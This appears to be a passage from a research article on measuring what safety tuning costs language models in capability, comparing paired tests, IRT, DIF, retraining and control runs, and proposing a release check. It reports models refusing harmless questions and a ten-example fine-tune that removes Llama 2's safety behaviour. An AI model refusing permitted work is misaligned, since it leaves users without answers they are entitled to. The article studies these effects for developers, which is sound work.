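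The gaps between base and tuned models are weaker evidence, because the researchers tested the two differently. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. Each base model began its 20 attempts with 20 different first tokens, and a small language model extracted the answers from its output. The tuned models had to write their answers in JSON, a data format, and ran at a temperature of 0.05, which is so low that their 20 attempts were probably almost identical. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, but only about a 20% chance if all the attempts are the same. The worked examples may also have helped the tuned models mainly with the format.

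On MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, giving an example widened the gap for Llama 3 70B. The base version was 6.78 points ahead without an example and 19.10 points ahead with one. This could be a real loss of ability, but the difference in testing also affects these results. The MedCalc tables also appear to contain a copying error, because they give the same eight scores for the Qwen3 8B base model without an example and the Qwen3 0.6B base model with one.

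On a harder maths test, Math-500, the choice of scoring software changed the result. With one program, the tuned version of Qwen3 8B scored 12.4 points below the base version, but with another, both scored 83.0%.

A model that fails under every prompt researchers try is more likely to have lost the knowledge, but another prompt might still work. A fair comparison would use the best prompt for each model. Developers should choose those prompts on one set of questions and compare the models on another, because the highest score on the first set is partly due to chance.

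### When the reference model fails for want of a format

The opposite mistake is to underestimate the reference model. If that model often uses the wrong format, better formatting after tuning can offset a loss of knowledge, as in the earlier example where both models scored 60%. It can even raise the score despite the loss.

The Llama 3B base model scored 17 points higher on GSM8K when its prompt included worked examples, so a test without them would greatly underestimate its ability. Giving examples only to the base model, as Harmon and colleagues did, reduces this error, but then the base and tuned models receive different prompts. Testing both models with and without examples shows how much of a gain or loss depends on the prompt.

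This error is probably smaller when developers study safety tuning alone, because the reference model has often already learned to follow instructions. It can still occur if the reference model has had specialised training. In Harmon and colleagues' study, such training left some models answering in the wrong format.

### The probability of the correct option

For models with downloadable weights, developers can also look at the probabilities behind a multiple-choice answer. Suppose a reference model gives the correct option, A, a probability of 60%, B 20%, and C and D 10% each. After safety tuning, it gives 90% to the first word of a refusal, leaving 6% for A, 2% for B, and 1% each for C and D. A's probability has fallen by nine-tenths, but A is still three times as likely as B, so the model seems to have kept its knowledge.

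Takayama and Shimizu point out that the chosen option, the probabilities of all the options and the probability of the correct option are different kinds of data. In this example, only the full set of probabilities shows that the preference for A survived. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, estimate probabilities that users can't see by asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers. This method would not work for a question the model always refuses.

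A model's ranking of the options is more informative than the exact probabilities it assigns them. Fei and colleagues note that two models can rank the options identically and still differ in confidence. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) found that IRT predicted new answers better from right-or-wrong scores than from option probabilities, which it suggests are noisy and poorly calibrated. Random guessing among four options would rank the correct one first a quarter of the time, so developers need to check many items.

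A model that still gives the right option the highest probability may be unable to produce the answer without seeing the options. A low probability on the right option also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Developers usually read the probabilities before the model has written any reasoning, so a model that needs several steps to solve a problem could appear to lack the knowledge.

### Retraining the model briefly

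If a skill returns after a little retraining, the model may never have lost it. To avoid teaching the answers, researchers retrain on some questions and test on others. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* to argue that many apparent losses are spurious. They trained a new model on facts about 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on another 20,000 people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

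They then retrained the model on half of the old questions. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% when they did this at the 150-step point, and to 96% when they did it at the end of the new training. The retraining did not include the test questions, so the model must still have held almost all of the facts.

Their experiment with safety behaviour is less conclusive. Ten training examples designed to make Llama 2 7B Chat completely obedient cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusing harmful requests then raised it to about 99%. But ten examples might be enough to teach refusal from scratch. To rule this out, researchers would need to train a model with no safety training on the same refusal examples and see whether it learned more slowly. A slow recovery would not prove erasure either, because the retraining examples might be poor.

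*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes such losses to training that affects only the first few tokens of an answer. If so, writing the first few words of the answer for the model might be another quick way to find hidden knowledge.

### Hidden facts and erased facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (October 2026) that the same training can both hide facts and erase them. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B, with the answers about each group drawn from a separate list. They then trained it only on new people, with answers drawn from B's list. The model's recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on group A, and then slowly declined.

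The collapse happened because training moved the model's internal representations of all the facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. This hid the facts about group A but mostly preserved the differences between them. When the researchers subtracted the shared movement, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained, which came from changes specific to each fact that built up over time.

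They repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained model, using real facts that it already knew. After training on invented people, its recall of the old facts collapsed and recovered, but after training on real products it kept falling. The researchers then removed the largest single component of the change in each weight matrix:

$$W_{\text{edited}} = W_{\text{after}} - \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}.$$

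Here *u*₁ and *v*₁ are the directions along which training changed the matrix most, and σ₁ is the size of that change. The edit brought back most of the old facts, even after the training on products. Removing a random component of the same size made no difference. Unlike retraining, the edit uses no examples of the old facts, so it cannot have taught them again. It also undoes part of the new training, and the model's recall of the new facts fell.

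Safety tuning could plausibly hide knowledge in the same way. The collapse occurred when the new answers were concentrated in one part of the model's vocabulary, and refusals often begin with the same few words. But Palit and colleagues studied only factual recall, in one pretrained model, so someone would have to run the experiment on refusal training.

### Why a withheld answer still matters

If a model refuses a harmless question, the knowledge it has retained doesn't help the user. Few users will write eight worked examples before asking for help with a sum, and none can retrain a commercial model's weights to get an answer. A badly formatted answer is different, because a person can often understand it even if scoring software can't parse it. Bad formatting becomes a real failure when another program has to use the output.

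The cause still matters to developers because it determines the remedy. If the model refuses too much, they can change the safety examples, and if the scoring software misreads its answers, they can fix the software. If knowledge is gone, they may have to train the model on it again. Thede and colleagues separate what a model can do from what it does by default for a similar reason. Developers could do the same for each skill by reporting one score with an ordinary prompt and another with the best prompt they can find. If safety tuning lowers only the first score, the model can still do the task, but most users will get worse results.

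## Which method finds which loss, and how much data does it need?

A developer with one reference model and one tuned model will learn most from comparing their answers on each skill with a paired test, as long as each skill has about 100 items. Psychometric methods become worthwhile with results from hundreds of models, and can then find damage that no skill label covers. No single method catches every loss. The average hides a loss in one skill if gains elsewhere offset it, and DIF analysis can't detect an even fall across the whole benchmark.

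### When one skill falls and the others rise

In the earlier hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items, safety tuning cuts one of 20 skills from 40 correct answers out of 50 to 30, while the average stays at 80.0%. A flip count gives 62 lost and 62 gained answers, but it doesn't show where the losses are or how many are due to chance.

Scoring each skill separately reveals the fall, but 50 items are too few for the exact paired test to confirm it. With 12 answers lost and 2 gained, *p* is 0.0065 (0.013 for a two-sided test), above the threshold of 0.0025 for testing 20 skills. With 200 items and the same rates of change, 48 answers would be lost and 8 gained, and the same test would give a *p* of about 0.00000002.

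IRT does not solve this problem, because the skill's shortfall grows by 2.76 standard deviations between the reference and tuned models, just below the threshold of 2.81 required for 20 tests. A skill profile such as SkillEval's would show a lower value if it included the damaged skill, but so would a plain subtask score.

The IRT shortfall also depends on the assumption that stronger models do better on every item. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* by running six Qwen3 models 20 times on each item. They flagged items where accuracy failed to rise with the models' overall strength, using a cut-off that should flag about 5% of items by chance. The cut-off flagged 8% of items on MATH but 56% on GPQA, so a shortfall on GPQA would be harder to trust.

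DIF analysis would require developers to apply the same safety tuning to many models. If they all lost the same skill, its 50 items would stand out, each about 0.98 lower in log-odds. DIF could also find a loss scattered across subjects, such as worse performance on questions that mention poisons. But it would miss damage in only one model, and might miss damage that takes a different form in each model family. Cacioli found a correlation of only 0.11 between item changes in the Llama and Qwen updates. Those were ordinary version updates, but safety tuning may have more consistent effects.

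An invariance test on the 20 skill scores could detect a drop in the damaged skill's intercept. But the overall fit might hardly worsen, because the other 19 intercepts would be nearly unchanged. In *Scale length does matter*, D'Urso, De Roover and colleagues (2021) found in simulations that the fit indices CFI and RMSEA depend heavily on the number of items. They advise caution with both, especially when testing items one at a time.

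### When every item gets slightly harder

Now suppose that tuning lowers the chance of success on every item from 80% to 75%. The model might lose 100 correct answers and gain 50. A paired test on the whole benchmark gives a *p* of about 0.00003. On a typical skill, however, the model loses five correct answers and gains two or three, which is not significant even without a correction.

IRT would show the change as a fall in ability of about 0.29, with no shortfall in any skill. An invariance test would correctly pass, because the items still relate to ability in the same way. DIF analysis would flag no items. Scott, Fayers and colleagues (2010) explain in *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* that the estimated DIF effects across a test sum to roughly zero, so if all the items change equally, every estimate is zero.

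The same constraint can make unaffected items look as if they have changed, which Scott and colleagues call pseudo-DIF. The effect is small in the first case, because the other 950 items would each need to appear only about 0.05 easier to balance the 50 damaged ones. In a ten-item test with five items each damaged by 0.98, the damaged items would each appear 0.49 harder and the other five 0.49 easier.

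### How many items does a skill need?

If tuning makes a model lose a share *l* of a skill's items and gain a share *g*, the number of items a paired test needs is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{z_1\sqrt{l+g} + z_2\sqrt{l+g-(l-g)^2}}{l-g}\right)^2.$$

Here *z*₁ sets the significance threshold. It is 1.645 for a single test at the 5% level that looks only for losses, and 2.807 for 20 such tests with a Bonferroni correction. Setting *z*₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss. The exact test needs slightly more items than these:

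| Fall in the skill | Lost | Gained | Items needed, one skill named in advance | Items needed per skill, 20 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24% | 4% | 40 | 90 |
| 10 points | 14% | 4% | 110 | 240 |
| 5 points | 9% | 4% | 320 | 690 |

Fifty items are therefore enough to check for a 20-point fall in one skill the developer already suspects, but not to search 20 skills for such a fall. Many published subject labels cover far fewer than 50 items. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 questions. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score fell by 27.5 points in military science, which had only four questions. It fell by 3.2 points in medicine, which had 57, while the average for the whole knowledge test rose by 2.3. Neither fall is strong evidence about the subject as a whole.

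Repeated runs remove chance flips, so a search needs fewer items. If all the gains in the table and an equal number of losses are due to chance, enough runs to remove them would reduce the items needed to find a 5-point fall in a search of 20 skills from 690 to about 260 per skill. For a 20-point fall, the number would drop only from 90 to about 63.

### How many runs does an item need?

The number of runs needed per item depends on whether developers want to describe the benchmark or judge a single item. Cacioli estimated that three runs per item would give a reliability of 0.90. This reliability measures how consistently runs separate easy items from hard ones, which is simple when the model gets many items right every time or wrong every time. For a single item, even a fall from three correct answers in three runs to none gives a *p* of 0.10 in a two-sided exact test.

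Xu and Wu ran each model 50 times on every question. They counted an item as changed if its accuracy moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In 2,700 comparisons, they found 255 improvements and 202 losses. Average scores often rose while some items got reliably worse. On hard maths, for example, the average rose by 7.3 points while 6% of the problems got worse. When they shuffled each item's answers between the two models 1,000 times, no item met the criteria for change in at least 95% of the shuffles.

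The paper stresses that a single run per model detects none of the 457 changes, which is inevitable because a comparison of one answer with one answer can never be significant. Single runs can still point to some of the losses. In one randomly chosen run from each model, 175 answers went from right to wrong, and 87 of these were on items with a reliable loss. This caught 43% of the 202 reliable losses, but half of the 175 flips were on items without one.

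The benchmarks also have to leave room for scores to change. In a trial of 30 MMLU-Pro questions, Xu and Wu found only two on which any of the three models scored between 10% and 90%, so they chose harder tests. Requiring scores in that range suits a study of partial changes, but it would also exclude a question that one model always gets right and another always gets wrong. For safety tuning, developers should keep a set of questions that the reference model always answers correctly, because failures on those would be the clearest sign of damage.

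### How many models do psychometric methods need?

Scott and colleagues suggest at least 200 people per group for DIF analysis by logistic regression, although they cite a study in which 100 were enough for items that were neither very easy nor very hard. Zwick concluded that Educational Testing Service could probably lower its minimum sample sizes if it improved its flagging rules.

The required number depends on the size of the effect. *Differential Item Functioning DIF Sample Size Nomogram* uses a *t*-test with a standard deviation of 1.88 in log-odds. For two equal groups and an effect of size *D*, that approach gives

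$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.88\,(z_1+z_2)}{D}\right)^2 \text{ per group}.$$

A fall from 80% to 60% has a *D* of 0.98. Developers need about 58 models per group for an 80% chance of detecting it if they test one item, and about 176 if they test 1,000 items with a Bonferroni correction. These figures assume independent groups, but tuned models are not independent of their reference models.

Invariance tests need at least as many. *Measurement invariance of the inventory of Callous‑Unemotional traits in different age groups* puts the usual minimum at 200 per group, and D'Urso and colleagues treat 250 as a small sample. *Differential Item Functioning Related to Age in the Reading Subtest* reports that the usual advice is to have about 1,000 people for stable estimates from standard IRT.

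AI researchers often work with small samples of models. Land and Bikel estimated about 80,000 parameters from the results of 114 models. To keep the calculation stable, they first estimated the models' abilities with a simpler formula. A sample of that size can be enough to estimate item difficulty, but it is smaller than usually advised for comparing two groups item by item.

### The methods side by side

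A pair in this table is one reference model and its tuned version. The numbers are rough guides based on the calculations above.

| Method | What it compares | Models needed | Items and runs | Loss found | Loss missed | Tried on safety tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Total correct before and after | One pair | A few hundred items, one run | An even fall | A loss offset by gains | Yes |
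| Scores by capability | Average in each category | One pair | About 100 items per category, one run | A large fall in a chosen category | A loss scattered across categories | Yes, benchmark by benchmark |
| Flip count | Each answer before and after | One pair | Any number of items, plus reruns of the reference model | Changes that cancel in the average | Where the damage is, and why | Mostly other training |
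| Paired test by skill | Lost and gained answers | One pair | 90 items per skill for a 20-point fall, 690 for 5 points | A net loss in a named skill | A small or scattered loss | Mostly other training |
| Repeated runs per item | Each item's accuracy | One pair | About 50 runs per item | A large fall on any item | Small falls on many items | Mostly other training |
| IRT shortfall or skill profile | Actual and expected answers | One tuned model and a pool of hundreds | Dozens of items per skill, one run | A weak skill, even without the reference model | A skill with few items; an even fall appears only in ability | Instruction tuning only |
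| DIF | Items at equal ability | About 200 pairs | Any items that are not saturated, one run | Items that tuning tends to make harder | An even fall, or damage in one model | No study found |
| Invariance test | How scores relate to ability | 200 pairs or more | About 20 skill scores, one run | A shift in what the test measures | A shift in one skill that barely affects the fit | No study found |

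A DIF study needs far more data than a repeated-run comparison of two models. Two models answering 1,000 items ten times each produce 20,000 answers. A DIF study with 200 pairs of models would produce 400,000 answers even if each model answered every item only once, and someone would also have to safety-tune 200 models. Cacioli collected 80,000 answers from small models on one consumer graphics card. Long reasoning takes more compute. Xu and Wu's 135,000 answers took about 230 million tokens, and their 100 hard maths problems used more of those tokens than their 500 knowledge questions.

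Using IRT to shorten the test would reduce the data needed but could hide a loss. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, half of the MGSM items, chosen by difficulty, ranked models almost exactly as the full test did (a correlation of 0.97 on models that weren't used to choose the items). But a subset that preserves rankings might leave out most of the items that test a damaged skill.

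Paired tests by skill should be the main method for a developer with one model. They need no pool of models and no assumption about ability, and anyone can check the result by counting. They also measure the effect of the tuning run on that model, which is what the developer wants to know.

IRT is a useful addition when someone else has already estimated item difficulties, because the developer then needs only the tuned model's answers. DIF and invariance tests better suit a large laboratory or a research group that wants to know what a safety-tuning method does to models in general. Even these groups should start with flips and skill scores, which will reveal any large loss sooner.

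Generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that accounts for differences between items, are an intermediate option. NIST used them on results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. They estimated item difficulties and usually gave more precise uncertainty estimates than simple averages. A developer could also use them to analyse repeated runs, items and skills together, although that application would be new.

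### Separating the safety data from fine-tuning itself

Even a clear loss after safety tuning may have little to do with safety, because further training on any narrow set of examples can disturb other skills. In their paper on SAVeR², Sun and colleagues attribute the whole fall in reasoning scores to safety alignment. But comparing only the reference and tuned models can't show how much of the fall ordinary fine-tuning would have caused.

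To find out, developers can train a third model from the same reference model, using the same settings and the same amount of neutral data in place of the safety data. If the score on the damaged skill falls from 40 correct answers to 37 with neutral data and to 30 with safety data, about three of the ten lost answers come from fine-tuning itself and seven from the safety examples. Fifty items would be too few to measure this split precisely. Users lose all ten answers whatever the cause, so the release decision should depend on the full drop, while the split helps developers choose a remedy.

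The neutral data should resemble the safety data in everything but content. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a study of fine-tuning that makes models misbehave, paired all but one of its harmful datasets with a control that had the same prompts, subject and format but different answers. The controls changed behaviour very little on average, so the harmful answers probably caused most of the change.

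Safety tuning cannot copy that design exactly, because a control that paired the same harmful prompts with helpful answers would train the model to be dangerous. Developers can instead use harmless prompts with answers that match the form of the refusals. Huang and colleagues used the DirectRefusal data, which has one-line refusals, so a suitable control would be 1,000 harmless questions, each with a one-line thought and a short correct answer. If training on these also halved the model's maths score, the damage would come from training it to stop reasoning rather than from training it to refuse.

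One control run may be misleading. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that the effect of ordinary fine-tuning on safety scores varied with the dataset, the number of passes over it and the base model. Developers should therefore train both versions with several random seeds.

Comparing models trained on equal amounts of data does not isolate the effect of safety training if both datasets teach safety. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained a rival safety method on the same prompts as its own. This made the comparison between the two methods fairer, but it could not show how much capability either one removed relative to neutral training. The side-by-side training runs by Yoon and colleagues and by OpenAI's researchers come closer to measuring that loss, but neither study tested a full set of skills item by item.

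### A release check, step by step

A developer could combine these methods into one check before releasing a safety-tuned model:

1. Fix the skills and user groups before looking at any results, and give each enough items for the smallest loss that would matter. The list should include factual recall, instruction-following, harmless requests that sound harmful, and the main languages the model serves. Each language should get the same questions.

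2. Run the reference model twice on everything, to measure how many answers change without any tuning. Mix these runs with those of the tuned model. Xu and Wu tested their three models one after another over two weeks, so a change in OpenAI's servers during that time could look like a difference between models. The control matters even more when models sample their answers, as they did at a temperature of 0.6 in the flip counts by Harmon and colleagues.

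3. Train and test a model on an equal amount of neutral data, as described above.

4. Score refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. On Xu and Wu's instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 585 fewer correct answers than GPT-5.5 out of 15,000. Answers that failed only because of their format rose by 581, and other wrong answers by 6. With looser format rules, the 3.9-point fall shrank to 0.04 points.

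5. Test losses against gains in the whole benchmark, in each skill and in each group. The test of the whole benchmark catches an even fall, and the others catch concentrated losses. Developers should also read the lost answers, since a pattern that crosses the skill labels may be obvious to a person.

6. Confirm any suspected loss on fresh items. Scott and colleagues describe a similar safeguard, in which researchers split their data at random and use one half to check what they found in the other.

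Retesting flagged skills on fresh items also reduces the total number of items needed. In the 20-skill example, a first round with 50 items per skill and an uncorrected 5% threshold would flag the damaged skill about 87% of the time, along with about one sound skill by chance. Testing those two on 100 new items each, with a threshold of 0.025, would confirm the real loss about 97% of the time. Together, the two rounds would use 1,200 items and have about an 84% chance of finding the loss. A single corrected round would need about 1,800 items for an 80% chance.

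### Publishing results item by item

Outsiders can run few of these analyses from published averages, because counting flips, testing one skill or estimating an item's difficulty requires knowing which questions each model got right. In April 2026, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argued that developers and researchers should publish every item, the model's response, its score and the test conditions whenever law and ethics allow.

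OpenEval, an archive built to show that this is feasible, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The researchers who built it also took 1,000 simple deduction puzzles, each asking which animal another animal fears, and grouped them by which models got them right. The groups matched the correct answers, with almost all the "wolf" items in one group and all the "sheep" items in another. The scores therefore partly reflected which animals a model tended to name, which an average conceals. A change in that habit after tuning could look like a gain or loss in reasoning.

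One objection to publishing test questions is that they can leak into training data. According to the paper, developers can filter out known questions more easily, and publishers can hold some items back or delay their release. This is a reasonable answer for old benchmarks, but for a release check, the fresh items in the last step need to stay private until the developer has used them.

Another objection is that publishing item-level records takes extra work. Nobody has to rerun the models, but someone has to convert, check and store their existing answers. A shared format reduces that work for each contributor, although the archive still needs maintenance. Publishing should add little work for a developer who already keeps item-level records for a release check.

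Other item-level data are available. Xu and Wu released all 135,000 responses, Cacioli released code and data for both version updates, and Harmon and colleagues promised logs for every benchmark they used. Land and Bikel point to Every Eval Ever, another archive that accepts item-level results. These sources are large enough to estimate item difficulty on some benchmarks and to practise the paired tests.

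They are much less useful for studying safety tuning. OpenEval has between 11 and 252 models per dataset, and a collection of separately released models rarely includes the version from just before safety tuning. Even Arda and colleagues' much larger collection yielded only 81 before-and-after pairs, and those were for instruction tuning. Developers have these versions because they save copies of a model between training stages. If they published item-level results for the copies from just before and after safety tuning, outsiders could count the losses directly, and the pairs from many developers might eventually be enough for a DIF study.
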